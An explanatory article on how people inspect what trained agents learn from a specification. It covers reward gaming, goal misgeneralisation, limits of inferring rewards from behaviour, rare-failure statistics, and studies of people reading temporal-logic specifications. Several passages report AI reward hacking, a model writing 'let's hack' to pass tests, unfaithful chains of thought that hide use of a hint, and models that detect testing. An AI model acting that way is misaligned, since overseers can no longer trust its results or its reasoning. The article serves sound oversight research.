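# Human inspection of what learned agents do under a given specification

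## What it means to inspect a learned agent

Human inspection of a learned agent means checking whether a system that acquired its behaviour through training does what its makers intended. An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment over time, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model that edits files on a computer. Older software of this kind followed rules written by a programmer, and a colleague could check it by reading them. The makers of a learned agent specify only what it should achieve, and a training procedure produces the behaviour, so they must then find out what that behaviour is.

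The specification is the statement of what the agent should do. It can be a logical formula, a short program that awards points, or a stream of ratings from human judges. The intent is what the people behind the specification want, whether or not the specification captures it.

### How training produces behaviour

At each moment, a cleaning robot is in some state, made up of where it stands, what its camera shows and how full its bin is. It picks an action, such as driving forward or opening its gripper, and the action leads to a new state. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which nowadays is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states and actions in order. The reward function gives a number for each step. This robot's designers chose to give one point whenever a piece of rubbish drops into the bin, and nothing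 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, uses a similar example of a recycling robot that earns reward for each can it collects and must decide, based on its battery level, whether to search, wait or return to its base to recharge.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

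$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps later is worth about a third as much as a point now. The robot goes through many runs, most of them clumsy at first, and after each batch the training procedure shifts the network towards the actions that preceded high returns. The network learns only from the points and from what the training rooms happened to look like, and no one ever tells the robot that the room should be clean.

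### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose a room holds ten pieces of rubbish and the robot can bin one per step. If it clears the room and stops, its return is about 6.5. If it clears the room, spends one step tipping the bin out on the floor, and repeats this forever, its return is about 9.5. The second policy is better by return, the only measure that training uses, but the room never stays clean. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the title phrase for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. They compare this to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the mark.

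If the designers subtract a point for each piece of rubbish that leaves the bin, the robot no longer gains by tipping the bin. But in every training room the rubbish lay in the corner by the window, because the people preparing the rooms dropped it there. The policies "find rubbish and bin it" and "go to the corner by the window and bin what is there" earn the same return in those rooms, so training does not favour either one. If the robot learned the second policy and is put in a kitchen with crumbs under the table, it will steer neatly round the chairs to the corner and stay there.

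This second failure is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to features of the environment that are correlated with the reward during training but not later. *CoinRun* (2023) gives a formal definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward. The agent has misgeneralised if there is another reward $R'$ such that the agent acts as a maximiser of $R'$ in both the training environments and the new ones, but a maximiser of $R$ would act this way only in the training environments. For the robot, $R$ rewards getting rubbish into the bin and $R'$ rewards getting to the corner.

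By definition, goal misgeneralisation requires competence. If a robot jams itself against a kitchen chair, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) classifies the failure as capability misgeneralisation. It separates the two because the usual remedies for capability failures can make goal misgeneralisation worse. A better internal model of room layouts frees the robot from the chair, but it also gets a corner-seeking robot to the wrong place more efficiently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If the gripper cannot reach under the table, we learn nothing about the robot's goal from what it does in the kitchen.

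The formal definition concerns how the agent acts, and an agent can act as if it maximised $R'$ without having a goal in any richer sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, states that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading AI systems have. It says that, in practice, most alignment research therefore works on whether systems behave as intended.

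### Validation and verification

Inspecting a learned agent involves comparing what people want, what they specified, and what the agent does. Analytics India Magazine reported that a team at DeepMind called these the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. Engineers have long distinguished validation, which checks the specification against the intent, from verification, which checks the system against the specification. The Singapore Consensus builds its chapter on developing trustworthy systems around these two checks.

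The bin-tipping robot passes verification with top marks. An inspector who only counted points would pick it over an honest one, and only validation, meaning someone asking whether points are what the household wants, exposes the trouble. The corner-seeking robot is the other way round. Its trouble does not lie in how the reward function counts rubbish, so validating the reward would turn up nothing relevant, whereas verification in the kitchen fails at once. (Verification in the training rooms succeeds, which is why it matters so much where one looks.)

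In *STL*, a study of people reading specifications in a formal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) count a specification as valid only if every plan that satisfies it succeeds. By this standard, the robot's original one-point reward is invalid from the start, even if no robot ever tips out a bin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes a defect in a training criterion from a prediction about the system, because a learned policy need not maximise the criterion that trained it. The robot, for example, may never have discovered tipping during training. A person who finds the loophole by reading the reward therefore knows that something could go wrong, but not whether it has. Good behaviour doesn't show that the reward is sound either, since a longer training run on the same reward might find the loophole.

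The two failures are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The designers chose the training rooms as well as the reward, so one could fairly say that they specified the task badly by using rooms with rubbish in a single corner. The label matters little to an inspector, who needs to know whether to change the points or the rooms and cannot tell just from seeing a robot stand idle in a dirty kitchen.

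### What there is to look at

An inspector can read the specification, watch samples of the agent's behaviour, or examine the internals of its network. If the agent is a language model, the inspector can also read the reasoning it writes before it acts.

Reading the specification takes little effort and can be done before training. Someone who sees "one point for each piece dropped in the bin" may well think of tipping. It is much harder to predict from the text what training will produce. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes and revises reward functions, includes a run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions for the task, and all eight passed a screening before training, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. When a language model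 writes the specification, the person checking it also cannot rely on remembering what they meant by it.

Watching a learned agent is a more reliable way to judge success on some tasks than on others. Two of the benchmark's authors watched videos of trained simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation with the benchmark's own score of 0.78 for table-top jobs such as pressing buttons and opening drawers, 0.36 for a robot that assists a patient, and 0.26 for humanoid bodies that had to walk or crawl. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes the lower correlations to the fact that success in these tasks depends on quantities that are hard to see. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

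Two raters are very few, and the benchmark score is also doubtful, because simple hand-written controllers earned comparable scores on the humanoid tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Some of the low correlation may come from errors in the score that the raters did not share. Still, the force on the patient's arm is a clear enough example of something a video does not show.

What an inspector can learn also depends on which behaviour they watch. An inspector who sees the cleaning robot twenty times in rooms like the training rooms cannot tell whether it seeks rubbish or corners, just as the training procedure could not. According to the Singapore Consensus, language models can now often detect that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

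Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), writing from the tradition of safety-critical engineering, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, and that assurance also requires a thorough understanding of how a system works inside. For conventional software that understanding starts from the design, but a trained network has no design documents explaining what each of its numbers does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, after training, what the parts of a network represent and compute. With the cleaning robot, they would look for a part of the network that responds to rubbish wherever it lies, and check whether the choice of direction depends on that part or on the window. Some developers already use such methods to supplement their alignment tests of large models. According to the Singapore Consensus,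 it is still unclear whether these methods work better than simpler ones.

The cleaning robot writes nothing down, but many language models write out a "chain of thought" that people can read. The Singapore Consensus cites a system that wrote "let's hack" while looking for ways to pass the tests on its programming work without solving the problems. But it also cites models that presented a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint, such as a pattern in which the right choice was always "B". Training that puts pressure on the reasoning itself may teach a model to obscure it. An admission of a fault in the chain of thought is therefore good evidence that the fault exists, but the lack of one is rather weak evidence that the model has no faults.

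### From inspecting to revising

In her MIT thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Serena Booth (2024) names four interactions that people must be able to carry out easily if a system's learned behaviour is to match their intentions: specifying, inspecting, modelling and revising.

*Building Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024), an abstract for a talk, describes inspecting as assessing the behaviours that an agent learns from a given specification. The inspector takes the reward as it stands and examines what the agent learned from it. Writing the specification is a separate task, which Booth found experts often get wrong in a study of reward designers. Her contribution to inspection is a set of methods that search for revealing examples to look at.

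Modelling is the step in which people use the examples they have seen to form a mental picture of the agent, which lets them predict what it will do next. Booth thinks people need accurate and flexible pictures but mostly lack them. She suggests, among other things, showing people counterexamples of alternative behaviours. For the robot, this might mean playing one of its runs in the kitchen next to a run by a robot that does look for rubbish.

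Revising the specification completes the cycle, and it is the least developed part of the scheme. Her earlier abstract, *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* (2023), treats alignment as the product of iterative design and ample testing, and lists as an open question how the components can be combined to help people design better specifications over successive rounds. The thesis, a year later, speculates about that question at the end. Someone who can see a fault may still not be able to fix it. The repair described earlier takes away a point for every piece that leaves the bin. The robot therefore loses points when the caretaker empties the bin in the evening, and a policy that kept the caretaker away from the bin would now score higher. The inspection was correct and the revision followed from it, but the revision introduced a new flaw.

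### What different kinds of evidence can show

Measuring how well people inspect an agent requires knowing the right answer, either what the agent actually learned or whether the specification is sound. The available studies establish that answer in different ways, with different drawbacks.

A mathematical argument about inspection assumes a hypothetical inspector. It can prove that no inspector could distinguish two agents using a certain kind of data, which no number of experiments could do, but the result holds only under its assumptions. Experiments with volunteers usually take place in environments small enough for the experimenter to work out every answer, so they give reliable error rates, but only for grids and toy games. Tests of a tool that picks examples or explains a network may measure only the tool, in which case a good score doesn't show whether anyone who used it understood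 the agent better.

In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and another searches for it, so the answer is known and the model can be large and realistic. But this method only tests for flaws that somebody thought of and knew how to plant. Studies of human raters compare what people approve with what is correct, which limits them to questions where the experimenters can establish the correct answer. Reports from systems in training and use involve real agents and real stakes, but there is no known answer to check them against, the company that built the system is often the one reporting, and they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

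## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal in theory

An inspector who could watch a learned agent for as long as they liked, and never misread what they saw, would still be unable to answer certain questions about it. Some of these limits have been proved. The proofs help ordinary inspectors distinguish questions that more watching would answer from those that need a different kind of evidence.

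### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, assumes that it is optimal, and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes a key difficulty with this, which is that the observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem that describes this set. Write the reward as a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same table for an agent that follows its policy $\pi$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

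$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the agent's expected return from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that departing from the policy for a single step does not lead, on average, to states with a higher expected return. An observed policy rules out only the rewards that violate one of these inequalities.

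A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, even that of a robot that cleans well, because every policy is optimal when no action earns anything. Amin and Singh note that no series of experiments can exclude this reward. This should not trouble an inspector much, because the theorem only concerns which rewards are consistent with the behaviour, and a robot without any goal would be very unlikely to clean a hundred different rooms. Doubling every reward or adding five to every state's reward is also harmless, because neither changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh treat such rewards as the same reward in different units.

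The ambiguity that matters is between rewards that agree where the inspector has looked and disagree elsewhere. Suppose the cleaning robot starts in a hallway and can move one square per step or stay put. A short route to its charging dock takes four steps and crosses a mat on the second. A long route takes eight steps and avoids the mat. One possible reward gives 1 point for every step that ends on the dock. Another gives the same, plus 0.6 points for every step that ends on the mat. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns from the hallway are:

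| What the robot does | Return, dock only | Return, dock and mat |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route and stays on the dock | 7.29 | 7.83 |
| Takes the long route and stays on the dock | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| Stops on the mat | 0 | 5.40 |

Both rewards favour the short route, so the robot's runs are identical under either of them. Now someone puts a wardrobe across the short route, just beyond the mat, and the first row of the table is no longer possible. An optimal robot with the dock-only reward goes the long way round, while one with the other reward drives to the mat and stays there for good. Ten thousand more runs without the wardrobe would not have helped the inspector predict which. (The video game CoinRun, where the coin in the training levels always lies at the far right, sets the same puzzle on a larger scale.)

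*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how ambiguous the reward remains given unlimited data of various kinds. If the inspector sees what an optimal agent would do in every state, the remaining candidates are exactly the rewards with the same optimal actions. If the inspector sees only the agent's runs, the only constraint on the reward in states the agent never enters is that it must not make going there worthwhile. A robot that never enters the study could have a large reward for shredding the papers inside, if it also has a large enough penalty for crossing the threshold. If someone then carries the robot into the study, the penalty no longer deters it from shredding the papers.

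Whether this matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. Skalse and colleagues write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for whatever someone wants to work out from $R$. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ also have $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Most kinds of data are sufficient if $g(R)$ is an optimal policy for the same environment. Comparisons by a rater who never errs are an exception, because they reveal only which run is better. If a rater errs more often on close calls, the error rate also reveals how close each call was.

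In a new environment the test can fail badly. Suppose that driving forward on a wet floor takes the robot left or right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for left and 0 for right. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes left, the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any action whose consequences differ between the training environment and the new one. For any number, some reward function fits the training behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. In this strong form, the result requires rewards that depend on where an action happens to lead.

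### Changing the environment

The wardrobe revealed the answer immediately, which suggests that an inspector should vary the environment on purpose. Amin and Singh first let the inspector decide without restriction where each action leads. The inspector lets the agent choose between staying in one state and switching to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each experiment halves the candidates for the most rewarding state, and the same procedure finds the least rewarding one. In each remaining state, the inspector then lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent changes its choice gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about twenty experiments are enough.

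Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rebuild the world like that, so they also tested an inspector who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square carried a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1, and the rest nothing. When the rewards were estimated from a single random maze, even the best of a hundred such estimates was wrong by more than 5 points on some square. They found it effective to choose a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

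Later proofs need few environments. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two are typically sufficient. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that one is never enough in its setting, and that two or more must be "different enough". Both papers assume that an agent's choices include a particular mathematical form of randomness, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that people do not behave this way. A trained network may not either, and it may not pursue the same reward in every environment.

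Varied environments relax the limit on identifying an agent's goal if the agent is regular enough to have one and the environments vary in the right respect. For example, an inspector who rearranges all the furniture but always leaves the short route open learns nothing about the mat.

### What a clean test is worth

Many inspectors do not need to know the agent's goal and would be content to know how often it fails. Here the difficulty is the number of runs. Let $p$ be the probability that a run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

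$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for that case.

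After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, not that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that 300 runs include at least one failure is $1 - 0.9999^{300}$, or about 3%, so the inspector will almost certainly see nothing wrong. The bound of 1% is correct, and the true rate is a hundred times lower. But if the agent's owners then run it a million times, they should expect about 100 failures. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the inspector would have needed to watch 30,000 runs without seeing a failure.

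Failures this rare occur in trained agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one run in 110,000, so a test of 300 runs would have had roughly a 0.3% chance of including a fall. They also consider a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Random testing would then take at least 100 million miles. By the rule above, it would take 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one per 100 million miles.

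All of this assumes that the inspector recognises each failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an inspector notices each failure with probability $q$, a clean test bounds only the rate of noticeable failures, and the bound on the true rate becomes $3/(qn)$. An inspector who misses half the failures can claim only that the true rate is below 2% after 300 clean runs. For the simulated care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with several kilonewtons, $q$ was close to zero for anyone relying on the video, and no number of runs would have made up for that.

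### When the conditions of use differ from the test

The derivation assumes that the tests and the later runs are drawn from the same pool of situations. Suppose the robot fails in one kitchen in five and never fails anywhere else. If only one test room in 10,000 is a kitchen, the failure rate in testing is 1 in 50,000, and 300 clean runs are to be expected. If one room in five is a kitchen once the robot is in use, it fails in 4% of runs, four times the supposed upper bound. The inspector's arithmetic was correct, but it estimated the failure rate for the wrong set of rooms.

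Two recent methods for language models need fewer tests but still rely on this assumption. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a bad output, however small, rather than counting failures. They then extrapolate to the worst query that a larger number of users would send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. The paper does not study a change in the kind of query, and expresses the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 queries, but these were 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests. They were randomly split between "evaluation" and "deployment", so the two sets were bound to resemble each other. Real users' queries might differ more from the test queries, and a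 model that can tell a test from real use could also behave differently in the two, which a random split would not reproduce.

Training can also create the difference by itself when the reward is a network that has learned to predict human ratings. People usually check such a reward model by its average error on rated examples. Suppose the model is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 steps, but on the remaining step it gives the cleaning robot 1 point instead of 0 for holding a wrapper up to the camera. Its average error is 0.001, which looks excellent.

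An honest robot that bins something every other step earns about half a point per step, for a return of 5. A robot that holds up the wrapper forever earns a return of 10 under the reward model but 0 under the true reward, so training on the reward model favours holding up the wrapper. The regret, meaning the true return lost compared with the best policy, is then 5, even though the reward model passed its check. Mistakes like this arise easily when raters see only part of the scene.

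It is possible to say how large the discrepancy can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error on the rated examples, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which the new policy visits any situation more often than the examples contain it. Then the predicted and true returns of the policy differ by at most

$$\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The wrapper appears in one example step out of 1,000 and in every step of the new policy, so $C$ is 1,000 and the bound is 10, which equals the actual gap. If every situation makes up at least some minimum share of the examples, $C$ has a ceiling, and a small enough error guarantees low regret. The rarer the rarest situation is, the smaller the error has to be. We can therefore infer little about what the trained agent will do from an error rate unless we also know how well the examples cover the possible situations.

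Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposes a better measure, a distance between reward functions that treats equivalent rewards as identical. He shows that rewards a small distance apart produce policies with similar returns, even when the environment's dynamics change. Calculating the distance requires both rewards. Both are available when evaluating a reward-learning method on a problem whose true reward is known, but people usually train a reward model because they could not write down the true reward.

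### Searching for failures

An inspector can learn far more from each run by choosing its starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict from these conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent hardly ever failed, so they trained the network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed often. They then drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

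In a driving simulator, random testing took 1,000 episodes to find a crash, and the search took 5. For the humanoid, the search reduced the number from 110,000 to 33. Each figure is a median over five agents. The same predictor helps estimate the overall failure rate. The inspector tests risky situations more often than they normally occur, then gives each result correspondingly less weight so that the estimate is not too high.

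This is a large saving, and it relaxes the limit set by the $3/n$ rule. It depends on earlier versions of the agent having failed in similar ways, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. The predictor cannot learn about a fault that appears only in the finished agent. Their estimates also refer to a fixed distribution of starting conditions, so they do not carry over to kitchens outside it. A search that finds a failure gives the inspector a definite result, but how reassuring it is to find none depends on how well the search covers the kinds of failure that matter, and there is no simple formula for this.

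### One trajectory or all of them

An inspector who reads the specification instead of watching the agent can ask what behaviour the specification permits, and the answer depends heavily on how they phrase the question. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) write a problem as $P = \langle D, O \rangle$, where $D$ is the domain (the starting state and the effects of each action) and $O$ is the objective (either a goal or a reward function). They call a trajectory a trace, $\tau$.

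Their *prediction problem* is to decide, given $P$ and $\tau$, whether $\tau$ is a trace of an optimal solution. They call $O$ *underspecified* for a desired trace $\tau$ if some trace $\tau' \neq \tau$ could also result from an optimal solution.

In a simple example, a robot has to cross an open floor of ten by ten squares, from one corner to the opposite one, and earns a point on arrival. Every shortest path takes 18 moves, and there are 48,620 of them, all optimal. To decide whether the robot might go along the wall, an inspector only needs to count the moves on that path and check that no path is shorter. That solves the prediction problem, and the answer is yes. But a cat's bowl stands four squares across and four squares down from the start, and 17,640 of the shortest paths, or 36%, go through it. The inspector would not learn this from the correct answer about the wall.

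The owner needs to know whether every path the specification allows is acceptable. One bad path is enough to show that the specification fails this test, but showing that it passes requires the inspector to rule out bad paths among all 48,620, by enumeration or by proof. Siu and colleagues consider a specification valid only if every plan that satisfies it succeeds, so confirming validity also requires ruling out every failure. Rani and colleagues gave the volunteers in their user study the prediction problem, so a good score would not show that people can confirm that every path a specification allows is acceptable.

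The definition of underspecification is stricter than most owners would want, since a second optimal trajectory makes the objective underspecified even if it is just as good as the first. An owner usually has a set $A$ of acceptable trajectories and cares whether all the optimal ones fall within it. The definition of a *correct* specification in *Goals vs. Rewards* is lenient by comparison. The all-zero reward meets it for any feasible behaviour, because that behaviour is among the optimal ones. Its only flaw under these definitions is underspecification, since every other feasible behaviour is optimal too.

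These definitions also assume that actions have deterministic effects. If the effects are partly random, a single policy can produce many trajectories, so there is more to check. Training also may not find an optimal policy, so the robot's path may not be among the 48,620 paths.

Even if observers see the trained robot take the wall every time, a robot trained again on the same reward could go through the bowl.

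Access to an agent's internals could help with claims about all of its behaviour, because such claims are about the rule that produces the behaviour. If an inspector could establish that the robot's choice of direction depends on the dock and not on the mat, this would settle the wardrobe case without anyone moving a wardrobe. The proofs about identifiability don't rule this out, because they concern inference from behaviour, and two networks can behave alike on every training map while computing different things. Experiments have to show whether people can read such a rule from a real network. Even if they can, the finding applies only to the network they examined, and the next one trained on the same specification may behave differently.

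## Experiments on reading a specification and predicting behaviour

Several research groups have given volunteers a specification and asked them what an agent would do under it. The hardest of these tests use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must hold over time. A computer can check whether a run obeys an STL formula. Some learning systems also output STL formulas, on the assumption that people can read them to learn what the system has learned.

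### Always and eventually

STL starts from signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as a robot's distance from a flag. A statement like "the distance to the flag is below 1" is true at some moments and false at others. Two operators extend such a statement $\varphi$ over a stretch of time:

- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, read "always", holds at time $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
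- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, read "eventually", holds at time $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at one or more moments from $t+a$ to $t+b$.

Suppose a robot starts at home and wins a game by fetching a flag six squares away and bringing it back. Its owner writes

$$F_{[0,20]}\,\text{flag} \;\wedge\; F_{[0,20]}\,\text{home}$$

or "eventually at the flag and eventually at home", each within 20 steps. A robot that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies this formula. It is at the flag from step 6 onwards, and it was at home at step 0, before it moved. In conversation "and" often means "and then", so a reader may supply an order that the formula lacks. To require the order, the owner has to put one "eventually" inside the other:

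$$F_{[0,20]}\,(\text{flag} \;\wedge\; F_{[0,20]}\,\text{home})$$

Now the robot must at some point be at the flag and get home within the next 20 steps. The robot that stays at the flag fails.

In the repaired formula, the inner 20 steps start when the robot is at the flag, so it may arrive home as late as step 40. If the owner adds $G_{[0,20]}\,\text{safe}$ to keep the robot away from opponents, it can reach the flag at step 18, walk into an opponent at step 25, get home at step 30 and still satisfy every part of the specification. The ban on opponents has to run to step 40 to prevent this. A reader who imagines the robot making a quick, safe round trip will miss the problem, because that trip satisfies the formula.

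### Judging whether every permitted plan wins

Siu and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 62 adults. They recruited from a volunteer pool at MIT that draws on the general public and emailed research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Participants earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each right answer, with a further $25 for the best scores.

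After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a starting position on a grid and a specification for the blue team in a game of capture the flag. Blue had to reach a flag, return it to the home region and avoid any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
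- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The formulas were short by engineering standards, with 17 to 49 symbols.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33% on average. But half the cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

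Participants answered "valid" much more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. This is the worse direction of error for anyone using such a check to catch faults, because a missed fault goes into the robot, while a false alarm only creates some extra work. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader who did this would miss the fault in the flag-and-home formula.

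Participants were very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, a difference the researchers call operationally negligible. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were highly confident in both cases, with no significant difference between the two. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

Participants preferred the English text and rated it easier, but the presentation made no significant difference to accuracy. This counts against the idea that unfamiliar symbols caused most of the trouble. Errors did not increase significantly with formula length or nesting depth, although they trended slightly upward and the formulas varied little in length.

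The average hides real differences between people. If everyone had the same 45% chance on every question, luck alone would spread the scores over 30 questions by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points. The observed spread was 20, so some participants were a good deal better at this than others. The study does not explain what they were doing differently.

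Earlier studies tested people trained in logic, usually on easier tasks. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) gave students in a logic course and researchers several tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same operators but no clock times. One task was to judge whether a specific run satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but also signs of a similar bias. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except in one round of the study, for runs that did not match the formula.

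Siu and colleagues also cite work by Rick Vinter and others on Z, another specification language. Computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on habits from ordinary language when reading formulas, especially formulas that mentioned familiar things. The "and then" reading of the flag formula would fit this pattern, though Siu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Claims that formulas are easy to read

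The experiment matters because many papers offer temporal logic as a way to express learned behaviour so that people can inspect it. In one learned formula that Siu and colleagues quote, if a quantity $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, a second quantity must stay at or above 3.31 from time 473 to time 490. Otherwise, a third must be below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491. People who can put this formula into words may still be unable to predict what a system obeying it would do.

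To find out how often researchers had checked, the team searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science to support their method, but none of the three built the cited findings into it. None of the 25 tested its specifications on anyone other than its authors.

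One query in one database can miss relevant work, and this one did not cover papers that made no such claim. Still, zero out of 25 is hard to attribute to an unlucky search. In *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) similarly complain that researchers routinely evaluate explanations of learned agents without consulting people. They add that researchers who do consult people often ask how confident they feel or how well they think they understand, and the experts in the STL experiment would have scored very well on such questions.

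### Drawing example runs before answering

One possible remedy is to make inspectors work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried this with 55 people in a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). A blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant saw ten maps, each paired with a specification, and judged whether the agent would always win, this time with only two possible answers. The specifications were longer than before (43 to 97 symbols), and their only temporal operators were "always" and "eventually".

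A control group judged whether each specification was valid without any extra steps. The other participants first had to draw runs on the map. They needed three runs that satisfied the specification and won to call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost to call it invalid. For some of these participants, software checked each run against the formula and rejected any that broke it. The rest received no feedback.

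The control group averaged 62%, the group that drew runs without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. The differences were not statistically significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

The two drawing requirements provide unequal evidence, since one losing run proves a specification invalid but three winning runs cannot prove it valid. Consistent with this, when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly accepted it were more likely than those who rightly rejected it to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They had understood the formula well enough to draw winning runs that it allowed, and then took those runs as a reason to approve it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing examples may have fixed people's attention on one part of the space of possible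 runs.

Some correct rejections also rested on bad reasons. Without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew did not satisfy the specification, with errors ranging from missing a deadline by one step to ignoring whole clauses. The accuracy figure includes cases where a person correctly called a specification invalid but supported the answer with a losing run that the specification forbids, so some of the answers counted as correct were right by accident.

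The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit from feedback. After the researchers excluded eight people who had plainly given up, 13 remained in the control group and 15 in the feedback group. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference between these groups of about 6 points worse to 16 points better with feedback. The exclusions make the result even less certain, because the team chose the criteria after seeing the data and removed four people from the control group but only one from the feedback group. If those four were the weakest, removing them made the control group look better than it was.

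The study also did not confirm the bias towards accepting bad specifications. People were about as likely to judge a specification correctly whether it was valid or not, with no significant difference between the two. That may be because a two-way choice or better instruction reduced the bias, or because ten questions per person were too few to show it. With ten questions and a 65% chance of answering each correctly, luck alone would spread people's scores by about 15 percentage points, which matches the spread the researchers observed. One therefore can't tell skilled inspectors from lucky ones from their scores, so it is unsurprising that education and expertise had no significant effect either.

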